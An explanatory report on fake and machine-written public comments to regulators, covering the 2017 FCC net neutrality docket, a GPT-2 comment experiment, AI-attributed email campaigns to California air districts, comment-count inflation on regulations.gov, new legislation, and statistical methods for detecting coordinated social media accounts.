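However, the study also reported that most verifiable comments favoured repeal. The fake comments favouring repeal used real people's details, so a search for fake addresses missed them. Broadband for America, the industry group that promoted the study, also funded the campaign that produced those fakes. Removing only one side's fakes can distort a docket more than leaving them all in.

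### A template with interchangeable phrases

In November 2017, the data scientist Jeff Kao showed that 1.3 million comments favouring repeal, which had looked unique, came from a single template. According to Quartz, each comment urged the FCC to undo the rules, contrasted ordinary people with bureaucrats, and praised the earlier policy, always in that order. Only the phrases changed, so the earlier policy was "a light-touch approach" in one comment and "a free-market system" in another.

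The template had about 20 places where the phrase could vary. With three options for each, it could produce

$$3^{20} \approx 3.5 \text{ billion}$$

different comments. If a program chose among them at random 1.3 million times, only about 240 pairs would be identical, so a search for exact copies would find almost nothing. Kao instead used natural language processing to group comments with similar content. Once similar comments are side by side, the fixed order of ideas is easy to see, much like the fixed sentence frames in SCIgen's papers.

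Hitlin and colleagues counted 6% of the comments as unique, or about 1.3 million, while Kao was left with only 800,000 after removing duplicates and clusters. Some of the difference may be templated comments that the near-duplicate check missed because they varied enough to fall below its 0.95 threshold.

A template like this is stronger evidence of deception than plain copying, because an honest campaign has little reason to make every letter look independently written. But it doesn't show whether the people named had agreed to take part, since a website could offer each willing supporter a newly shuffled letter. The template doesn't identify the sender either. Quartz noticed that Pai also used the phrase "light-touch", but any supporter of repeal could have copied it from him. Kao found a similar template behind about 100,000 comments opposing repeal.

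Kao removed more than 17 million duplicates and close matches, which left 800,000 comments, 99% of which supported the rules. Stanford CIS's *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018) used the remaining comments to describe what Americans had told the FCC. They are a good source of arguments but a poor sample of everyone who commented. Fortune (2017) quotes Kao's view that many of the removed comments came from "legitimate public mailing campaigns".

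### Asking the people named

Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) describes two attempts to verify comments by asking the supposed commenters whether they had sent them. The Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 of them, and 72% said they hadn't posted the comment. The Startup Policy Lab emailed a random sample of 450,000 commenters the text filed under their names. Among those who replied, 88% of the people linked to comments for repeal denied sending them, compared with 4% of those linked to comments against it.

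The survey could detect stolen identities but not invented ones, because an invented person can't deny having written a comment. Many emails to commenters who supported the rules bounced because the addresses were fake, so the 4% doesn't show that nearly all the comments on that side were genuine. The 88% is also uncertain, because very few people on the repeal side replied, and those who were angry about the misuse of their names may have been more willing to answer.

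GAO's own survey about the docket was also limited to people who replied. Of these, 63% confirmed their comment, 24% denied submitting it and 13% couldn't remember. The share of denials is far below the roughly 80% of comments that investigators judged fake, probably because most of the fakes used an address that had no real person behind it or belonged to someone who didn't reply.

Other agencies had this problem too. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies and estimated that 5% to 30% of them, depending on the agency, had not sent the comments.

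### What the company records showed

The New York attorney general's office had something that outside researchers lacked, which was access to companies' internal records. Its May 2021 report attributed the fake comments to three sources:

- A campaign funded by Broadband for America produced more than 8.5 million, all for repeal. The group spent 4.2 million US dollars on it, or about 50 cents per comment.
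- A 19-year-old in California filed more than 7.7 million in support of the rules. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy*, the student was studying computer science and used software to generate the names and addresses.
- Another 1.6 million or so, also in support, came from a source that the investigators couldn't identify.

The industry campaign relied on lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them. They were supposed to find people who agreed to have a comment filed in their names. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes one chain of contractors. Broadband for America paid a political consultancy, which passed the work to a second company. That company hired a small advertising firm, which claimed that more than 1.5 million people had agreed.

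None of them had consented. The firm had copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen database posted online in 2016. Most of the rest came from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier. A client who asked for proof of consent would have received records that looked complete. Comparing the names with other lists exposed the records as false, and this kind of duplicate check doesn't depend on the comments' wording. BuzzFeed News had published similar findings about the firm in 2019, so journalists could discover part of this without the attorney general's powers.

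The investigators found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but did not find that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", so they concluded that the companies had not broken New York law. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) reports that three more later paid a combined $615,000.

By these figures, roughly nine in ten genuine comments supported the rules. Subtracting the 9.3 million fakes from the 13 million comments for the rules leaves about 3.7 million, and subtracting the 8.5 million fakes from the 9 million for repeal leaves about half a million. The totals are too rounded for a more precise estimate, but it makes sense that the share is lower than Kao's 99%, since this estimate includes people who signed form letters.

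### Why duplicates are weak evidence of fraud

Form letters are lawful, and people who sign one may fully agree with it. They were also common long before 2017. The Technology Policy Institute counted 700,000 identical comments in favour of the FCC's 2014 net neutrality proposal, while opponents of the proposal used 25 different form letters.

A ban on duplicates would have rejected most of the genuine comments in 2017. About 4 million comments were genuine, but only 1.3 million were unique. Even if every unique comment was genuine, about two thirds of the genuine comments were duplicates, so duplication had a specificity of at most about 33% as a test for fakes.

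Treating duplicates as fake could still have had a positive predictive value (PPV) as high as 87%, but only because so many comments in this docket were fake. Suppose that 5% of the comments in another docket are fake, that all the fakes are duplicates, and that genuine commenters use form letters as often as they did in 2017. Then only about 7% of the duplicates would be fake, and an agency that discarded all duplicates would mostly be discarding genuine comments.

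### Three categories of comment

The 2021 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) separates problems that the debate about the FCC often mixed up. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), the consultants' report behind the recommendation, describes a mass comment campaign as organisations arranging for many people to submit identical or nearly identical comments. Computer-generated comments are written by software. Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who didn't submit them.

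The main groups in the FCC docket fall into different categories, and different evidence settled each case. The groups may overlap.

| Comments | Number | Category | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle for the Net's letter | 2.8 million | Mass | The organiser's account of its largest upload |
| Comments from the repeal template | 1.3 million | Mass and computer-generated | Kao's text analysis |
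| The student's comments | 7.7 million | Mass and falsely attributed, to invented people | Email addresses, then the attorney general's investigation |
| The industry campaign's comments | 8.5 million | Mass and falsely attributed, to real people | Denials by the people named, then company records |

The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) reports that everyone who worked on the ACUS recommendation agreed that using other people's names was wrong. They disagreed about whether agencies should discourage mass campaigns. Some said yes, because the campaigns add work and rulemaking isn't a vote. Others thought agencies could learn from them about public values or how well people would comply with a rule. Some also saw a use for computer-generated comments, for instance if a bot found wrong legal citations in a proposal. ACUS didn't settle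 these disagreements, but it advised agencies on handling mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, including with software that groups duplicates.

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) argues that such comments were not yet a crisis, because there was no evidence of widespread harm to the rules themselves. That is plausible for an agency that ignores comment totals, but less reassuring for people whose names were misused or for anyone trying to find a substantive comment among 22 million.

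### Machine-written comments to a Medicaid docket

Kao could find the template because its structure stayed the same. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Max Weiss tested what would happen without a template. He chose a federal docket on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The plan included requiring recipients to report their work.

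Weiss took 18,896 comments on similar plans in other states and replaced the place names with Idaho ones. He used them to train the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The model generated 179,034 comments. He read about 2,000 and picked the 1,001 most coherent and relevant. Some raised legal and financial objections, and others described invented personal experiences.

A program on an old laptop filed Weiss's 1,001 comments over four days in October 2019, with random pauses between them. After 897 comments, the website blocked the laptop's internet address, so the program sent the other 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss's comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 in the docket. He estimated that the operation would cost less than 100 dollars. When the comment period ended, he told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

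Weiss then asked people recruited online to tell his machine-written comments from those presumed to be human. He kept the 108 who passed a test with more obvious examples. They were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as guessing. They labelled 31% of the machine-written comments as a bot's work, but also 33% of the others. Some of the human comments looked suspicious because people had left in bits of a form letter, such as "[Insert Comment Here]".

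The experiment was a serious warning, but it didn't show that every text check would fail. The judges spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, saw only short ones and had no software. Weiss had also discarded about half of the comments he read. Two of the machine-written examples he published begin with the same 20-word sentence, so a phrase search might have linked some of the comments. But GPT-2 had been trained on comments that included advocacy groups' form letters, and real supporters of those groups might use the same sentence. Later campaigns written with newer models would contain fewer such repetitions.

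Weiss therefore recommended controls on how comments arrive. Websites could use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for bots, although bots eventually learn to solve them and some people with disabilities can't. The operator of the main federal comment site added Google's version in 2021. Agencies could also send a code to the commenter's phone or email and require it before accepting the comment. Someone with enough money could still obtain thousands of addresses, but doing so would leave a trail for investigators. People could no longer comment anonymously under this system, unless the agency also accepted unverified comments and labelled them.

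## AI-written comments to regulators in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 a regional air-quality regulator in California received more than 20,000 emails opposing one proposal and could not establish who had sent them. Nobody has shown that a language model wrote any of the emails, although news reports attributed them to AI. The better-supported complaint, as in 2017, is that some of the people named as senders never sent anything.

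### The emails to the South Coast district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted seven to five to reject staff-proposed rules that included fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and sales targets for electric ones. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, reports that emailed comments on the rules came through CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

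Nobody disputes that the campaign was coordinated. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for it. He says CiviClick told residents what the rules would cost and made it easy for them to write. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

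CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about one in 25 of them sent an email. An investigator with access to the company's records could test this account, since they should show who received a message and who responded.

The role of AI is less clear. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Clevinger denied using AI tools in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers them for personalising messages. A Sierra Club campaigner said he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. But the published evidence for AI authorship is mostly CiviClick's advertising, which doesn't show whether the company used AI for this client.

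Later accounts state the claim more firmly. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release, refers to more than 20,000 "AI-generated comments" as a fact. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes a coalition of local governments as saying that "many" of the people staff contacted knew nothing of the emails, although the actual number was three.

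Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district became suspicious after reviewing the emails' language patterns and metadata (information about a message, such as its sending address). One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several others came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address is weak evidence, because a platform that sends letters for its users might legitimately send them all from one address. The misplaced thanks are stranger, but a careless person could make that mistake as easily as a program could.

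### What five replies can show

Staff then contacted 172 of the people named and asked whether they had sent or authorised the emails. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they had no knowledge of the letters.

Three out of five is 60%, but a sample this small says very little about the other emails. The exact 95% confidence interval runs between two values, $p_L$ and $p_U$. At the lower one, three or more denials in five replies would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper one, three or fewer would:

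$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{5-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{5}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{5-i}=0.025$$

The solutions are about 15% and 95%. Applied to 20,000 emails, that is anything from 3,000 to 19,000 unauthorised ones.

Even this range assumes that the five were a random sample of the senders, which is as doubtful here as it was in the 2017 surveys. If we assume nothing about the 167 who did not reply, the unauthorised share among the 172 could be as low as 1.7% (only the three who denied it) or as high as 98.8% (everyone except the two who confirmed). If 5% of the letters were unauthorised, that would be about nine of the 172, and it would not be surprising if three of those nine people were among the five who replied.

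Contacting more people would only partly help. To estimate the share to within about ten percentage points, the district would need around 90 replies, which would mean contacting more than 3,000 people at the same response rate. The replies would still come only from people who chose to answer. The district would do better to follow up with the original 172 by telephone and post until most had responded.

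The district called its check inconclusive, which is right for the batch as a whole, but three denials are still a good reason to demand CiviClick's consent records. A person can forget clicking a button in an online appeal, but a similar complaint arose in North Carolina, where two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders hadn't written them. Takemura reports that CiviClick helped produce that campaign too.

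Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But Klink points out that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have changed the outcome.

### The Bay Area letters

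The Bay Area case involves far fewer letters but has better evidence of forgery. The Common Sense Coalition, which the business association Bay Area Council organised, used the platform Speak4 to email board members of the local air district. Speak4 also advertises its use of AI. Sierra Club (2026) says the emails demanded studies of the rules' social and economic effects, and regards such demands as a familiar way to delay regulation.

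The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people whose names were on emails they had not agreed to send. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the software company sent at least 85 letters. If it sent exactly 85, including those ten, at least 12% were unauthorised. This minimum is much higher than the South Coast one because the journalists found more forgeries in a much smaller batch.

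Green also found lobbying disclosures showing that the oil company Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council didn't say what the money was for. The Chronicle had already reported forged emails by March, before that quarter began, so the payment could have funded those emails only if it covered an earlier bill. In the spring, the district's staff recommended delaying the phase-out of gas water heaters by a year. Green reports that they had taken note of local opposition, but the letters may not have been the deciding factor.

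Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast emails (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*, 2026). Twenty-two state and local officials then asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March 2026, according to Takemura, and none of these offices appears to have announced a result since. In 2017, company records showed where most of the fakes had come from. Nobody outside the California campaigns is likely to see the equivalent records without an investigation.

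### Few AI-written comments in two FCC dockets

Other regulators may receive few AI-written comments. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* tested all 144 comments in two sets of FCC proceedings, one on telephone networks and one on satellites. Pangram classified 131 of the comments as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, and found some signs of AI in the other 11.

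The filing from Embratel, a satellite company, was one of the mixed cases. Its opening sections, on topics such as foreign ownership, scored near zero, while several later sections with more routine arguments scored above 50%. The institute suggests that lawyers wrote the core and used AI to draft the rest. That is a reasonable reading of the scores, but the institute doesn't report asking the company.

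Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote the institute's post using prompts and data from its staff. The post discloses this at the start, so it is an example of AI-written text that doesn't deceive readers. The AI authorship doesn't make the counts less reliable, since they came from Pangram.

The small number of comments is a more serious limitation. Even if they had been a random sample of everything the FCC receives, two in 144 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 5%, which would be more than a million comments in a docket the size of the one in 2017. But they came mainly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, and neither proceeding attracted a mass campaign. The institute says that AI flooding is more likely where large numbers can simulate popular support. Pangram seldom flags human text but can miss most rewrites by some models, so the two positive results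 are more trustworthy than the 131 negative ones.

### Whether arguments give a machine away

If wording is unreliable, an agency might look at what comments argue. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments to 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026, 30.6 million of them to the FCC. They then had five language models, the newest of them GPT-5, comment on how each proposed rule from 558 dockets should change. Another model split the comments into separate claims, and yet another judged whether the claims matched any point people had made about the same proposal.

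Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a human claim, depending on the model and how the researchers prompted it. Most of the rest made new points on topics that people had raised. The models matched how people write and frame an argument much more often, at 65% to 82%. The table shows some of the differences in content, and most of its model figures are for GPT-5-mini.

| | Models | People |
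|---|---|---|
| Claims that recommend modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Claims that oppose the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Procedural arguments | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Arguments about values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Arguments from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Provisions of a proposal that they discuss | 78–99% | 46% |

People concentrate on the few provisions that affect them, while AI-written comments cover nearly the whole document and include suggested adjustments. The AI-written comments also contain fewer citations and specific facts.

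These differences are large on average but too small to judge one comment. Suppose that models wrote 5% of the claims in a docket and that they argued like GPT-5-mini. Of the procedural arguments, the share from models would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.603}{0.05 \times 0.603 + 0.95 \times 0.157} = 0.17$$

so five out of six would still come from people. An unusual argument isn't suspicious in itself either. Half of the provisions that drew any comment drew no more than two, so real people often make points that hardly anyone else makes.

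The figures also come from models that were free to choose their position. Someone running a campaign will tell the model which side to take and supply the arguments. The South Coast emails opposed the rules, which the models in the benchmark seldom did, so a search for mild procedural comments would probably have missed them even if a model wrote them all. Giving the models a persona, such as a trade union, or two real comments as examples did little to make their claims more accurate. Comments from a campaign that does no more than this might therefore still show the pattern, but those from a campaign that supplies its own talking points could easily not.

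Similar arguments may be a better sign of coordination. If a thousand differently worded emails make the same four points in the same order, they probably have a common source, as the comments from the 2017 repeal template did. But members of an honest association who receive the same briefing will also repeat its points. A shared mistake is stronger evidence than a shared opinion. If the misplaced thanks to Nastri had appeared in hundreds of emails, it would have been hard to believe that they were written independently. Even then, the mistake would not have shown whether the people whose names were on the emails had agreed to send them.

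### The comment count on regulations.gov

A docket can appear to have far more comments than it received. Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, used to ask anyone who attached a file how many people or organisations it represented. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that a user could enter any number up to 999,999 and the site would add it to the docket's total. When they tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, its count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

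Reporters had been using these totals to measure public interest. In the summer of 2026 they reported 500,000 comments on proposed changes to the rules for federal grants. The site listed 496,606 comments as received, but the agency had posted only 164,654, which Marcum and Haddad treat as close to the true count. That is still a very large response, but about a third of the number reported.

The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 and changed the description of the count six days later. It has not corrected the old totals. Marcum and Haddad looked for earlier abuse by comparing the received and posted counts for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. The two counts were close for most rules but very far apart for a few.

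| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated entries |
| Bureau of Land Management | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The researchers' own test |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus Canada aircraft | 656,575 | 4 | Probably an inflated entry |
| Federal water protection rule | 121,798 | 2,095 | The agency posts one copy of each form letter |

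The water rule shows why a gap alone doesn't prove manipulation. The Environmental Protection Agency had posted 47 records, each representing a mass campaign, and these probably account for much of the difference. The question on the form also had a legitimate use, because a group that followed ACUS's advice and filed one comment with 10,000 signatures needed somewhere to enter that number.

Agencies and journalists should therefore audit the count before analysing the text. They can compare comments received with comments posted, find out how the agency handles form letters, and check any claimed number of signatures against the attached file. Running Pangram on all 164,654 posted comments about the grant rules would have revealed nothing about the other 332,000, because inflated entries have no text. Such entries also cost nothing to make, whereas the 2017 industry campaign paid about 50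 cents per comment.

A real increase in volume isn't evidence of AI either. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) found that regulations.gov published about 46,000 rulemaking comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The first increase, which was sixfold, came well before chatbots. Much of the growth comes from a few dockets that attract very large organised responses.

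### Confirming senders

The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal and a human check on every submission. Checking at the time of submission avoids the problem with the 172 follow-up messages, where a lack of reply could mean almost anything because the agency was asking months later. If an agency emails a code first, as Weiss recommended, a person who doesn't respond hasn't confirmed the comment.

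A code sent by email would stop someone who files a comment under a real person's name and email address, but not a forger who uses the name with an address he controls. A test that the sender is human wouldn't stop a worker paid to type in other people's names.

These checks burden everyone who comments. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine, worries that people will stay away if they have to provide data that might leak. She suggests asking for something small, like a ZIP code. Residents can easily provide one, but anyone working from a marketing list already has their ZIP codes. Another planner, Nader Afzalan, suggests letting people comment anonymously after validation. Their names would stay out of the public docket, but whoever validated them would still know who they were, which may be enough to discourage an employee from criticising an employer.

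### Disclosure by campaign firms

A disclosure rule would instead put most of the burden on the organisers. A regulator could require any firm that submits letters in bulk to name its client, hand over its templates and keep proof that each person agreed. These requirements would have answered most of the open questions about CiviClick and Speak4 without asking residents for anything more. The rule might deter small groups that can't manage the paperwork, and donors to unpopular causes would lose some privacy.

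The proof would need checking, since the consent records in the 2017 industry campaign were false. A disclosure rule would also miss people who act alone, like the student who filed 7.7 million comments that year. California's law against deceptive bots covers commercial transactions and votes in elections, according to the Assembly committee's summary, so it doesn't seem to cover comments to a regulator.

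### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make federal agencies verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments and adopt a policy on computer-generated comments. The bill describes mass comments as a vital part of rulemaking and would not change how agencies consider them. It was still a proposal when a House committee listed it for a meeting on 22 July 2026.

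The bill's verification rule addresses a narrow problem, since a person could still pass the check while submitting a machine-written comment or forging a neighbour's name. The bill doesn't require agencies to confirm identity, which protects anonymity but does little about the problem in California. How much the rule would restrict access depends on which human check agencies choose, because some are difficult for people with disabilities.

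Another provision could make fakes harder to find by letting an agency post one example of a mass comment and state how many similar ones it received, instead of posting them all. The agency would supply that number itself, which is an improvement on the old regulations.gov count, supplied by whoever filled in the form. But Jeff Kao found the 2017 template by grouping similar comments from the whole docket, and a single example would not have shown him that the phrases were interchangeable. People also couldn't search the docket for letters falsely sent in their names. Agencies that use this option should at least let researchers examine the full set.

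### California's SB 1159

California has gone further by enacting a law, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 after final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), states that AI systems are not "persons" or members of the public under several laws on public records, meetings and rulemaking. It also forbids knowingly using AI to make it appear that a real person contacted a government agency. Without a special start date, the law will take effect on 1 January 2027.

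People may still use AI to write their own comments if they send about as many as an ordinary person would. That protects people who need help with English or have a disability. It should also protect residents who use a service like Britain's Objector, which looks for grounds to object to a planning application and drafts the letter, as long as they don't object to every application.

The ban applies only if the forger used AI, so a prosecutor would have to prove AI use, which CiviClick denies. A firm that used ordinary mailing software to put people's names on letters without permission would not violate this provision, although it might violate other laws. The harm to the people named is the same in both cases, so a ban on false attribution by any method would have made more sense.

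The law also lets agencies use tools to check for AI. The Assembly committee describes these as tools that AI developers must provide for recognising audio, images and video from their own systems. If the tools cover only those formats, they won't help agencies check emails.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They pointed out that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias. They feared that officials would question people about whether they had used AI, or would declare a real person to be a machine and ignore them. The legislature added the protection for personal use after these objections. It did not say how officials should decide what counts as ordinary participation, so people who comment often are still at risk.

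### Giving weight to substance

Comments aren't votes, so federal agencies can avoid much of the problem by giving less weight to how many they receive. A forged letter that repeats a known objection would then gain its sponsor almost nothing, and commenters wouldn't have to prove their identity.

Agencies do respond to substantive comments. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to provisions that agencies later changed or added, and estimated that the final rule adopted wording directly from 11% of the matched comments on changed provisions and 26% of those on new ones. But giving weight to substance favours people who can write like specialists. About 30% of all comments in the dataset had technical content, compared with nearly 10% of those from individuals. A tenant who can say only that a new heater would be unaffordable still gives the regulator real information, and a thousand such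 comments help show how common the problem is.

Language models will also make this approach more work, because they can produce long comments on every provision of a rule, and an agency would have to read them to find out whether they contained anything new. At least seven federal agencies already report using AI to help analyse comments. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) reports critics' warnings that this could make agencies' engagement with the public superficial. Invented personal experiences are also a problem, because they may look like valuable evidence but have no source that anyone can check.

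Ignoring the number of comments is harder for a body like the South Coast board, whose members include elected politicians with good reason to care how many residents object. A large email campaign targets that concern. A properly sampled survey would measure opposition better than counting emails, but the board would have to run one before each contested vote. Federal practice may change too. In October 2026, ACUS asked for views on how agencies should process public comments.

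## Coordinated accounts on social platforms

A regulator usually hears from each commenter once, but a social media account may post for years. Its history shows what it shared, when, and whose posts it reposted. Researchers compare these histories to find accounts that act together, much as others compare author lists and editors' decisions to find paper mills.

Platforms look specifically for deceptive coordination. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removes networks for "coordinated inauthentic behavior". *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) quotes Meta's definition, which covers accounts or pages that work together to mislead people when "the use of fake accounts is central to the operation". Outsiders can measure whether accounts behave alike, but they usually can't see who runs them,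 so most research detects coordination without establishing whether it is deceptive.

### From shared links to a network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that many later studies follow. An analyst picks a kind of trace, such as links, hashtags or images, and records which accounts left which traces. A program calculates how similar each pair of accounts is, drops the weak connections and groups the accounts that remain connected. A person then examines the groups. To include timing, the analyst can use "shared this link between noon and one o'clock" as the trace, instead of the link alone. Pacheco and colleagues used the method on campaigns about US elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrencies.

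Rare traces count for more than common ones. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, give each item $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of accounts and $n_j$ is the number that shared the item. If $x_{aj}$ is the number of times account $a$ shared item $j$, multiplied by that weight, the similarity of accounts $a$ and $b$ is

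$$s_{ab} = \frac{\sum_j x_{aj}\,x_{bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_{aj}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j x_{bj}^2}}$$

The result runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts that share the same items in the same proportions.

Suppose a collection covers 1,000 accounts. Half of them shared each of two news stories, which gives each story a weight of 1.10. Only five accounts shared each of four obscure blog posts, which have a weight of 5.30. Four of the accounts shared these links:

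| Account | Links shared |
|---|---|
| A | News story 1, blog post 1, blog post 2 |
| B | News story 2, blog post 1, blog post 2 |
| C | News story 1, news story 2, blog post 3 |
| D | News story 1, news story 2, blog post 4 |

A and B have two of their three links in common, and so do C and D. Without weights, both pairs would have a similarity of 0.67. With weights, they are far apart:

$$s_{AB} = \frac{2 \times 5.30^2}{1.10^2 + 2 \times 5.30^2} = 0.98 \qquad s_{CD} = \frac{2 \times 1.10^2}{2 \times 1.10^2 + 5.30^2} = 0.08$$

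Each of the other four pairs has one news story in common and a similarity of 0.03. An analyst who dropped every connection below 0.5 would keep only the one between A and B.

That connection could still be a coincidence. Four of the other 999 accounts shared each of A's two blog posts, so the probability that B would share both by chance is about one in 62,000. But 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so if every account had shared two such posts, about eight pairs would match on both by chance. A larger group is much better evidence. If the same five accounts had shared both posts, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

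### Allowing for busy accounts

Real accounts share hundreds of items, and the busiest ones share some of the same items even if nobody coordinates them. To estimate how much overlap to expect by chance, Silva and colleagues simulate 100,000 pairs of accounts that are as active as the pair being tested but pick items at random, with popular items picked more often. The p-value is roughly the share of simulated pairs that are at least as similar as the real one.

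Correcting for activity can change whether a pair of accounts looks coordinated. In hashtag data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the pairs simulated for the less active accounts were that similar, compared with more than 90% for the more active accounts. The typical similarity of two random accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each has used 500. A fixed cutoff would therefore flag many accounts just for posting a lot.

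Even after the correction, a low p-value for one pair of accounts is weak evidence of coordination. In a sample of about 800,000 pairs with something in common, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01, which is no more than chance would produce. Silva and colleagues instead combine each pair's p-values for links, hashtags and reshared posts, combine the results across all the accounts an account is paired with, and rank the accounts by the final value.

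They tested the ranking on nine sets of accounts that Twitter, now X, had attributed to state campaigns. Each set came with control accounts that had posted about similar topics at the same time. They measured the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random campaign account above a random control. Guessing gives 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the controls tended to look more coordinated than the campaign accounts. About half of the 9,822 campaign accounts had shared too little for the method to rank them.

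### Fans, newsrooms and protesters

Accounts may act alike without a hidden organiser, even when chance has been ruled out. Fans of a singer may agree to post the same hashtag at midnight on her birthday. Reporters at a newspaper share one another's articles within minutes of publication. Pacheco and colleagues give protest hashtags and the share buttons on news sites as innocent reasons for a cluster. The buttons can fill in part of the post for every reader.

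The random comparison can't exclude such groups, because it treats what people share as unrelated to their interests. Comparing suspects with other people who care about the same topic is fairer, but it still won't distinguish a fan club from a campaign that imitates one. Telling them apart requires checking what the accounts claim to be. Ten employees who promote a product are deceiving people if they pose as unconnected customers, but not if their profiles name their employer.

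### Chinese-language spam on Japanese-language X

Some coordination is so blatant that finding it takes almost no statistics. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, studied an archive of all posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X's language classifier had labelled Japanese. Many of the accounts wrote in Chinese. The researchers identified these accounts by their lack of kana, the phonetic characters that Japanese mixes with Chinese ones, and found 1,065,150 with at least 13 posts each.

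They then searched for repeated text after removing emoji, links, user names and spaces, which spammers vary to make posts look different. After this clean-up, the most common text accounted for 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which had matched exactly before. A text counted as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. An account counted as coordinated if at least half of its posts were such texts.

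By this rule, 734,173 of the accounts (69%) were coordinated. The cutoff hardly matters, because most accounts posted either almost only coordinated texts or almost none. But the rule is less specific than this split suggests. When the researchers applied it to a single month, it flagged 63.0% of the Chinese-language accounts but also 10.7% of the Japanese-language ones. Some of those Japanese-language accounts are probably spam too, but others may belong to people who post the same greeting every morning.

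X's suspensions offer a rough check on the rule. X had suspended 97% of the accounts the rule flagged as coordinated, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. If suspension were a perfect sign of abuse, the rule would have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 97% and a sensitivity of about 91%. But X doesn't publish its reasons, and it may have suspended the accounts for the same repetition that the researchers looked for. Ichikawa and colleagues treat the suspensions as corroboration, not as a measure of accuracy.

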